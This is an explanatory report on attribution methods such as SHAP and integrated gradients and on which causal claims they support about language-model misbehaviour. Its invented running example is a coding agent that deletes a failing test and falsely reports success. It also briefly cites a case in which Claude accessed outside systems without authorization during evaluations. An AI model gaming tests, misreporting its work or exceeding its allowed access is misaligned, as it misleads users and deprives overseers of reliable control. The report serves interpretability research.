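# When attribution methods support causal claims about why a model misbehaves

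## Three kinds of claim about why a model acted

Attribution methods divide the credit for a neural network's output among parts of its input or parts of the network itself. Each part gets an attribution score, a number that represents its share in the output or its influence on it. Some methods come from work on image classifiers, where they mark the pixels behind a label. Others come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what a network computes. People now apply both kinds to language models, and when a model misbehaves, they often read the scores as the reason. That reading is sometimes right, depending on what the method computed and which causal claim the reader draws from it.

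Take a coding agent, meaning a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. A user asks it to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The prompt contains the sentence "This ships tonight." The agent deletes the test and reports success. An investigator could then write any of these (the case and its figures are invented):

- "This ships tonight" has the highest attribution score of any sentence in the prompt.
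- The agent deletes the test in 40% of runs with that sentence, and in 10% of runs when a neutral sentence replaces it.
- Without that sentence, this run would have ended with a repaired program.

All three claims might be listed under "cause" in an incident report, but they need different evidence. The score is calculated, and some methods do this without changing the prompt. The two rates come from an experiment over many runs. The claim about this run concerns what would have happened in it with the neutral sentence, which nobody observed. The experiment doesn't settle that claim, because one run in ten goes wrong even with the neutral sentence, and this might have been such a run.

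### How a language model computes

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each layer of the network reads the current sum at every position and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while feed-forward blocks, which contain the units known as neurons, work on one position at a time. The numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position are its activations there. After the last layer, the model turns the sum at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for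 the next token.

The model has not written anything yet at this point. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates two processes within each step: the network produces a distribution over tokens, and then a sampler picks one. Both processes then repeat with the new token added to the text. At temperature 0 the choice is at least approximately deterministic. At a positive temperature it depends on a pseudo-random number generator, so the same prompt can lead to a deleted test on one run and a repaired program on the next. The 40% in the example describes this variation. Because each token becomes input for the next, an unlikely early choice can change everything the agent does afterwards.

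Apart from the sampler, a neural network has no randomness. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. An intervention replaces one of the equations. For example, a researcher can set H₁ to zero instead of computing f₁(X), run f₂ and f₃ as before, and look at Y. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls neural networks complete causal graphs because the graph fully accounts for how any input becomes an output. Epidemiologists never have a causal graph this complete. But a large model has far too many activations for anyone to intervene on them all, alone and in combination, so researchers look for shortcuts.

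The most common shortcut is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that one pass forward through the network and one pass back give the gradient for all the inputs, whereas changing the inputs one at a time takes at least one run for each.

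The drawback is that a gradient describes the slope at only one point. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² at x = 3 is 6. For a step of 0.1, that slope predicts a rise of 0.6, close to the true rise of 0.61. For the step from 3 down to 0, it predicts a fall of 18, twice the true fall of 9. Removing a sentence from a prompt is usually more like the larger step.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

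The standard way to sort causal questions is by the three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

Association describes which things tend to occur together. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where we observe x. For example, sales records alone can show that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

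Intervention is about what happens if someone acts. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x, whatever X would otherwise have been. For example, a shop might not be able to use old records to predict how doubling its price would affect sales, because earlier price rises happened under other conditions.

Test deletions can be more common in runs with the sentence about shipping tonight even if the sentence has no effect. Suppose that is the case, and that half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent deletes tests in 50% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and users write the sentence in 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones. The logs will then show deletions in 42% of runs with the sentence and 18% of runs without it. An experimenter who adds or removes the sentence by coin flip will find deletions in 30% of runs in both groups. Task difficulty is a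 confounder, a common cause of the sentence and the deletions, and an analyst who looked only at the logs would wrongly conclude that the sentence causes deletions.

A counterfactual claim is about a case that has already happened. Pearl writes it as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′. In his example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and the question is what he would earn had he finished. Surveys and experiments on other people bear on the question, but nobody can observe what Joe himself would earn had he finished.

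In Pearl's scheme, information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question from a higher one. Estimating the effect of an intervention from the logs requires further assumptions. A controlled experiment does not reveal the counterfactual, because nobody can treat a patient and then see how the same patient would have done untreated. Networks seem to be an exception because anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one thing changed, but researchers dispute whether replacing an activation in this way is enough to answer the counterfactual question.

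Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a pattern of activations in a layer correlates with refusals, one may conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening on that layer affects refusal under the test conditions. It does not follow that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to a new attack. When someone has already tricked the model into complying with a particular prompt, the counterfactual question is which change in the activations would have made it refuse that time.

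Which of these levels an attribution score belongs to depends on the method. The score may reflect how features occur together in data, a slope, or the result of real replacement runs. Because all three are called "attribution", it is easy to compute a score that supports only a weak claim and then report a stronger one. The wording of many published papers makes this mistake more likely.

One precaution is to state the estimand, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. An estimate is the number computed from finite data. In the confounded logs above, if difficulty is the only common cause, the estimand for "how often would the agent delete tests if every prompt had the sentence?" is the average of the deletion rates with the sentence at each level of difficulty, weighted by how common each level is among all tasks.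 This can be calculated from the logs alone as 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, the same as the coin flips gave. But the result depends on the assumption about difficulty, and Pearl notes that in a case like this the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption.

For interventions on a network, Asiaee wants the estimand to specify both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions. One of his tests swaps each of several internal variables with probability *p*. Results at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5 estimate different quantities, even on the same network with the same prompts. By this standard, the investigator's "10% instead of 40%" is incomplete because it omits which tasks the runs came from and what the neutral sentence was. Two neutral replacements, such as "This ships next month" and "The office is in Leeds", could lead to different rates.

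### Necessary and sufficient causes

Much disagreement about causes arises because "cause" has two meanings. A cause may be necessary, meaning the outcome would not have happened without it, or sufficient, meaning that adding it would have brought the outcome about. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines a counterfactual probability for each. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in cases where neither occurred, the outcome would have occurred had the cause been present.

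Experiments can still put limits on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. If the experimenter assigns the cause at random, and the outcome has rate *r* with the cause and a lower rate *s* without it, the probability of necessity is at least (*r* − *s*)/*r*. For the coding agent that is (40 − 10)/40, or 75%, and the upper limit is 100%. At least three quarters of the runs that went wrong with "This ships tonight" in the prompt would therefore have gone well without it. The probability of sufficiency is much lower, since between 33% and 44% of the runs that went well without the sentence would have gone wrong with it.

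This result is useful, but it depends on a large drop in the rate. Had the neutral sentence only brought the rate down to 30%, the limits on the probability of necessity would be 25% and 100%, and we would learn very little about any single run. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often required a doubled risk before they hold someone responsible for a harm. Their formula shows why that makes sense under a "more probable than not" standard, because the probability of necessity must exceed one half once the risk more than doubles. Even then, the probability describes a share of cases and doesn't identify which of the agent's bad runs belong to the three quarters.

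The same pair of ideas applies to parts of a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish activations that are necessary to maintain a behaviour from those that are sufficient to restore it, and stress that neither property implies the other. For example, if a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, each key is necessary but not sufficient. Mueller retells an old example from philosophy in which each cause is sufficient but not necessary. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle breaks. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other.

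The bottle example is a problem for the most natural definition of a cause. David Hume's version, which Mueller quotes, was that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". By that test, neither Suzy's rock nor Billy's broke the bottle. Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. An investigator who asks only whether each part was necessary will miss both causes.

### What the question "why" is about

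Even after we settle which kind of claim we are making, "why did the agent do it?" can be a question about what in the world produced the input, how the model computed this output from that input, or how training produced the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its language model, Claude, gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it was on the open internet. The misconfiguration is a good answer to "why did this happen?", but it is a fact about the test environment, which an investigator finds by checking how the machine was set up. Ranking the prompt's words or the model's activations would not reveal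 it. The misconfiguration also doesn't explain what in the model led from those instructions to those actions.

Zhang and colleagues group methods for answering questions about training under data attribution. The direct approach is to remove one example from the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. This requires a new training run for each example, so in practice researchers rely on approximations. The results describe how training shaped the model rather than what it computes on a given prompt, since two models with different training histories might compute the same thing on the same prompt.

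From here on, this report is about the computation, meaning which parts of a given input and which internal parts of a given model led to the output. The scores in the following sections concern this computation, but readers often take them as answers to questions about the world or about training as well.

### A model with two units

A very small example will serve for comparing the methods. Two internal units, *a* and *b*, each equal 1 when a cue is present in the prompt. The output is

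min(1, *a* + *b*),

that is, the sum of the two units with a ceiling at 1. An output of 1 means that the model misbehaves. In the observed case *a* = *b* = 1, and the model misbehaves. The baseline, the reference value that stands for a unit's cue being absent, is 0 for both. There is no sampling, and a method that needs values between 0 and 1 may set the units to them.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same small network, with two inputs in place of the internal units, to illustrate saturation, which occurs when a signal has already pushed the output as high as it goes. The network also has the same structure as the example of Suzy, Billy and the bottle.

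Mueller reports that redundancy is common in trained networks, but that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model; when several parts push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, and each remains visible. The two-unit model is therefore a harder case than most. But we know everything about it, so an odd result cannot come from an undiscovered part of the network. Every method in the following sections will give *a* and *b* a number, and these numbers will differ because the methods are used to answer different questions.

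## SHAP and the difference between observing a feature and setting it

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), now one of the most widely used attribution methods. It applies a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features of an input, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output on that input and a reference output.

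### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule starts from a value function v, which gives the winnings v(S) of every possible set S of players. The score of player i in a team of n is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in random order. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the players who arrive before i are exactly the members of S. The score is therefore what i adds on arrival, averaged over all orders.

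For the two-unit model, with a baseline of 0, v is 0 when neither unit is present and 1 in the other three cases. Whichever of *a* and *b* is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each unit's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

No single change to this model has an effect of 0.5. Setting *a* to 0 in the observed case doesn't change the output, because *b* keeps it at 1. Setting *a* to 1 when both units are 0 raises the output by 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that go into the average.

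Different contributions can also produce the same average. Suppose the model misbehaves only when both units are active, like the safe that needs two keys. The unit added second now gets all the credit, so each unit again scores 0.5.

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one unit from the observed case | 0 | −1 |
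| Effect of adding one unit to the baseline | +1 | 0 |

An investigator who sees only the scores can't tell whether disabling one unit would stop the misbehaviour. The four values of v would show this, and the software already uses them to compute the scores.

Shapley values use this average because no other rule meets all four of these conditions. The scores add up to the total winnings (efficiency). Two players who always add the same amount get the same score (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If two games are combined into one, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games (additivity). These conditions are about sharing credit fairly, and none of them requires a score to equal the effect of changing a feature.

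### What the model outputs when features are missing

A model can't run on a partial input, so the missing features need replacement values. The example with the two-unit model used a fixed baseline of 0. SHAP more often averages over data, and there are two common ways to do this.

The conditional version averages the output over the cases in which the known features have the same values as in the case under study, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Here E is the average, X_S is the features in S, and x_S is their values in the case under study. The interventional version, which many papers call marginal, sets the known features to those values, draws the others from the whole dataset, and averages the output, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

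*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the example data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At the point (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
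|---|---|---|
| v with no feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional averages differ only for x₂ alone. Whenever x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1, so the conditional average is 1. But setting x₂ to 1 doesn't affect x₁, which is still 1 only half the time, so the interventional average stays at 0.5.

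The conditional version thus gives 0.25 to a feature that the function never uses. This does not violate the dummy condition, because that condition applies to v, not f. Learning that x₂ = 1 changes the conditional v, since anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

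### The argument for setting features

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. They distinguish an object's features in the world from the numbers the algorithm receives as input. The real features x₁ and x₂ may share a cause, or one may affect the other, but the algorithm's inputs affect only its output, so we can set x₂ to 1 without changing x₁. Setting some inputs doesn't alter the distribution of the rest, so E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] in Pearl's notation equals the interventional v(S). The only causal fact needed to compute it is that the inputs cause the output.

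In Pearl's scheme, the conditional v belongs to the level of association and the interventional v to the level of intervention. In the confounded logs, the sentence "This ships tonight" had no effect on the coding agent. A conditional score would still assign it part of the credit for a deleted test, while an interventional score would assign it none.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calculates how much credit an unused feature can receive. If a linear model uses only x₂, with coefficient β₂, and the two standardised features have correlation ρ, then the conditional score of x₁ is ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that conditioning gives the same scores as averaging the results under two assumptions, that x₁ causes x₂ and that x₂ causes x₁, but the data support neither assumption.

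Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was correct and the definition mistaken, and they wrote partly to stop others from changing the software to match the definition. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular implementation for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default. Other packages, such as shapr, compute conditional scores, so a chart labelled "SHAP" could show either kind.

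### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example above. Rozenfeld, who prefers this version, admits that it could present a model with a child under 16 who holds a driver's licence. Nothing like this appears in the training data, so the model's output might be arbitrary. Kjersti Aas and Christopher Frye, each with colleagues, therefore favour the conditional version and have developed ways to fill in missing features with realistic combinations of values.

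This is a serious objection, because a model's behaviour on realistic inputs doesn't determine its interventional scores. If the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ give the same outputs on the data. But at (1, 1), the interventional scores of the first and second features are 0.5 and 0 for the function x₁, 0 and 0.5 for x₂, and 0.25 each for x₁x₂.

A developer could exploit SHAP's use of artificial inputs to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature such as race. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied only on such a feature when the input was realistic but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. As a result, SHAP attributed none of their predictions to race.

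The weight of the objection depends on the purpose of the explanation. The functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are different programs, and their outputs would differ once a new combination of inputs appeared in use. An explanation of what a program computes should therefore give them different scores. But someone explaining a routine decision may not care how the model treats children with driver's licences.

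Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had argued for the interventional version with Janzing, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Its value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z], where Z is a region of realistic inputs. It sets the features in S, draws the others from the data, and excludes unrealistic inputs, which a trained classifier can detect. Taufiq and colleagues find that correlations between features affect ManifoldShap much less than they affect the conditional version.

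The compromise fails when two features never differ. In the example, setting x₂ to 1 and leaving out the unrealistic point (0, 1) leaves only (1, 1), so the value for x₂ alone is 1 again and each feature scores 0.25. To find out which of two such features a model uses, an investigator has to separate them artificially.

### Causes in the world

Some people who ask for an explanation want to know how the features depend on each other, as well as how the model uses them. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) imagine two uses of the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with correlated features. In a court, x₁ is a record of reoffending and x₂ is race. A convict who asks whether the model used race should see a score of zero for race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity, and the output is the risk of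 a heart attack. They would give obesity some credit in this case, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

They recommend the conditional version for the hospital. But their reason is causal, and the conditional version would credit obesity even if losing weight had no effect on heart rate. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by applying the do-operator to the real-world features. Its value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], as in Janzing's argument, but setting one feature also changes any other feature it causes.

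The scores then depend on the causal graph as well as the model and the data. In the two-feature example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1, and each feature scores 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and x₂ scores 0.

Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores were nearly the same for both predictions, with most of the credit going to temperature. Season also got credit in the causal scores, since 13 degrees is cool for October in Washington and warm for December.

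To compute these scores, someone has to supply at least a partial causal order, for example that season affects weather. Heskes and colleagues concede that a complete causal model is rarely available. Their scores still explain a model's output. *cc-Shapley* (2026) contrasts them with do-Shapley values, which use the real outcome instead and so would explain a heart attack rather than the model's prediction of one.

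For the coding agent, a causal score in this sense might attribute the agent's behavior to the user's deadline, which led the user both to write "This ships tonight" and to describe the task carelessly. That could be useful to know, but it would not show whether the agent responded to that sentence or to the careless description.

### Features that matter and score zero

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the conditional and interventional versions a catch-22. They also object that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the example, x₁ alone would score 0.5. With x₂, an exact copy in the data, each scores 0.25, and a second copy would lower all three to about 0.17, although the model behaves the same on the data throughout. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore differ because only one listed a stand-in for race as a separate feature.

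Other objections apply to both versions of SHAP. One is that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the feature's size. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

The scores can also be a poor guide to action. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and x gets a SHAP score of +2. Raising x would lower the output, but the positive score might lead that person to expect the opposite. The next section's impossibility theorem about predicting the effects of changes also applies to SHAP.

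*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a stranger case, a function with three binary inputs in which x₁ works as a switch. The output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. All eight input combinations are equally likely, so the features are independent and the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP agree.

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features that is enough to guarantee the output and contains no unnecessary features. The two such sets here are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. Yet the SHAP score of x₁ is exactly 0. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when only x₂ is already known, but lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 when only x₃ is. After weighting, these changes contribute +1/24 and −1/24, which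 cancel, and x₁ adds nothing in the remaining cases.

SHAP can also give a nonzero score to an irrelevant feature. At (1, 0, 1), the switch points to x₂, so the values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee an output of 0. x₃ plays no part, but it scores 1/8. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

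Both scores are calculated correctly. The zero for x₁ comes from two real effects that cancel, and x₃ = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely on average over all inputs. But it would be wrong to conclude from the zero that x₁ makes no difference, or from the 1/8 that x₃ contributed to this output.

The critics have since worked on repairing SHAP scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problems to the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and proposes replacement functions that avoid all the known bad cases. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) also argues for keeping Shapley values but redefining SHAP scores.

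The software also only approximates these scores. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with exact ones on six small datasets, and the two matched completely for 113 of 3,200 inputs.

### SHAP on prompts and agents

For language models, the players are usually tokens, words or sentences of the prompt. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes how this works for a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The software hides subsets of the tokens and records how the probability of "unsafe" changes. It uses these changes to estimate a score for each token, then adds up the scores of the tokens in each word. The scores come from interventions, because the software alters the prompt and reruns the model, but their meaning depends on what replaces the hidden tokens.

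Deleting tokens can create a different prompt instead of a less informative one. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" without the 5. The model may then make errors unrelated to how much age matters, so TabSHAP removes the whole field instead. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a special mask token, on the view that this removes the meaning without adding anything artificial. That seems safe only if the model learned in training to treat the mask as a blank.

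*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the token's position but leaves its value open, so any token in the vocabulary could be there. This amounts to conditioning on the rest of the prompt, and it raises the same issue as conditional SHAP, though the method is not SHAP. If the other words make the missing token easy to predict, leaving it open changes little, even if the model relies on that token.

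Exact SHAP scores are also hard to compute. A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so running them all takes 1,024 runs for ten sentences and is beyond any computer for a few hundred tokens. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, runs only a sample of subsets and fits the scores by weighted regression. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the scores. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes both methods in a study of models that answer questions about images, with pieces of the question and image as players. A FastSHAP score is a prediction of the average over many interventions, so it is further from an experiment than the formula suggests.

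Language models also sample their answers, whereas Shapley's rule assumes that each set of features has one fixed value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this can stop the scores from adding up to the total. With two features, the formula adds v({*a*}) in the score of *a* and subtracts it in the score of *b*. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the two terms don't cancel. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the sum, but the paper warns that this also makes the model look less random than it is. If an agent deletes tests in 40% of runs, for example, chance determines whether the single stored run includes a deletion.

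The meaning of the scores also depends on the value function. In their experiment, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to name the likely disease from a list of symptoms. The value of a subset of symptoms was the similarity in meaning between the model's answer to that subset and its answer to the full list. Applied to the coding agent, this measure might give a sentence a high score for changing the wording of the final report, even if the agent deleted the test with or without that sentence. The share of runs in which the agent deletes the test would be a better value function, though it takes many runs for each subset.

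With few players, Shapley values can be computed exactly. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five components of the scaffolding around a language model agent, meaning the added instructions that guide its work, and evaluates all 32 combinations. It finds 183 cases in which a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. Choosing components one at a time by their individual benefit is therefore unreliable, and a single score for each component would hide these interactions.

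*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores an agent's tools by running the agent with different subsets of them, and reports that this method separates relevant tools from irrelevant ones. An agent could easily lack a given tool in normal use, so the objection about unrealistic inputs is weaker for withheld tools than for deleted words.

Words that seem to carry no information sometimes get high scores. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites work by Mohammadi, who calls this "token noise". The model may really react to filler words, which an investigator would want to know, or it may behave oddly when prompts have random gaps. Replacing the word with a harmless alternative in an otherwise intact prompt would help tell which explanation is right.

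Some Shapley scores are computed without altering the prompt. *TokenShapley* (2025) attributes each word of an answer to words in the source text. It computes exact Shapley values quickly because it computes them for a simpler model, which predicts a word by looking up the most similar stored examples. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that the scores depend on distances between the language model's activations for the answer and for the source. A passage may score highly because its activations resemble those of the answer, even though the model might give the same answer without it.

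## Gradient scores and whether input attributions predict the effect of changes

SHAP runs the model on many altered inputs. Gradient methods need far fewer runs, so they remain practical on prompts of thousands of tokens. They treat the embeddings as the inputs and compute one slope for each number in a token's embedding. They then reduce these slopes to one score per token, for example by adding up their absolute values.

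### From slopes to scores

The plain gradient scores a feature by its slope, and gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain the product by analogy with linear models, where people debug a prediction by looking at each coefficient times its feature value. In a linear model, that product is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to zero, but in other models the two may differ. In the earlier example of x² at x = 3, gradient times input is 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 9.

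Both scores can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy is called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the slope along the way. The score of feature i is that average multiplied by the total change in the feature:

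IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software averages the slope at between 20 and 300 points. For x² between 0 and 3 the average slope is 3, so the score is 9, which is correct.

The feature scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If there is only one feature, completeness forces its score to equal the effect of moving it from the baseline to its actual value, but if there are several, completeness fixes only the total.

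In the two-unit model, the output is min(1, *a* + *b*) and both units are 1, so the sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1. Both slopes are 0 there, so gradient times input gives each unit a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages each slope as both units rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until each unit reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each unit scores 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

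It helps to compare this with a model in which both units are necessary, such as one whose output is *a* × *b*.

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each unit | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of lowering one unit by 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Effect of removing one unit | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of removing both units | −1 | −1 |

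In this case, the plain gradient predicts the effect of removing one unit better than the method designed to replace it. But the gradient is zero for both units, and an investigator who concluded that neither matters would miss that removing both stops the misbehaviour.

### What a slope leaves out

Sarpong and Commey write that all gradient-based methods compute associations relative to a reference, and that these become causal only under further assumptions. This is true of features in the world, such as a patient's weight. But for the numbers a network receives, a derivative does describe the effect of very small interventions. For example, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.9 does leave the output at 1. Edits to a prompt are never that small, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

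Integrated gradients covers the larger step from a baseline to the observed input, so the choice of baseline determines which comparison the scores describe. In the two-unit model, the baseline (0, 0) compares the observed case with one in which both cues are absent. With the baseline (0, 1), only *a* changes along the path, the output stays at 1 throughout, and both scores are 0. Each set of scores is correct for its own baseline. A feature that already has its baseline value always scores 0, since the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels score 0 even when the model relies on their being black.

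For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, so the scores divide up the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on that baseline. Someone investigating the coding agent would rather compare "This ships tonight" with a neutral sentence. They could use the prompt containing the neutral sentence as the baseline if both prompts had the same number of tokens. Only the tokens that differ would then get nonzero scores, and these would add up to the difference between the two outputs.

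Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley method, which changes one feature at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They defend the straight line by arguing that no other path treats symmetric features alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper gives four new sets of conditions, each of which uniquely identifies integrated gradients.

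Sundararajan and colleagues relied on such conditions because they had no empirical test they trusted. When a score fails to match the effect of a change, the attribution method may be at fault, or the model may be reacting to an unnatural input, and they could not find a way to tell these apart. But none of their conditions requires a score to predict the effect of changing a feature, although people usually read the scores as such predictions.

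### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this reading has no general justification. One of their examples is a medical study that took near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial did not affect the trial's measured result.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. (Conditional SHAP doesn't meet the linearity condition when features are correlated, since it can give credit to a feature that the function ignores.)

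There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions that bend away from the case under study, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

Three functions of a single feature show why the theorem holds. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0.

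| Function | Score of x | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

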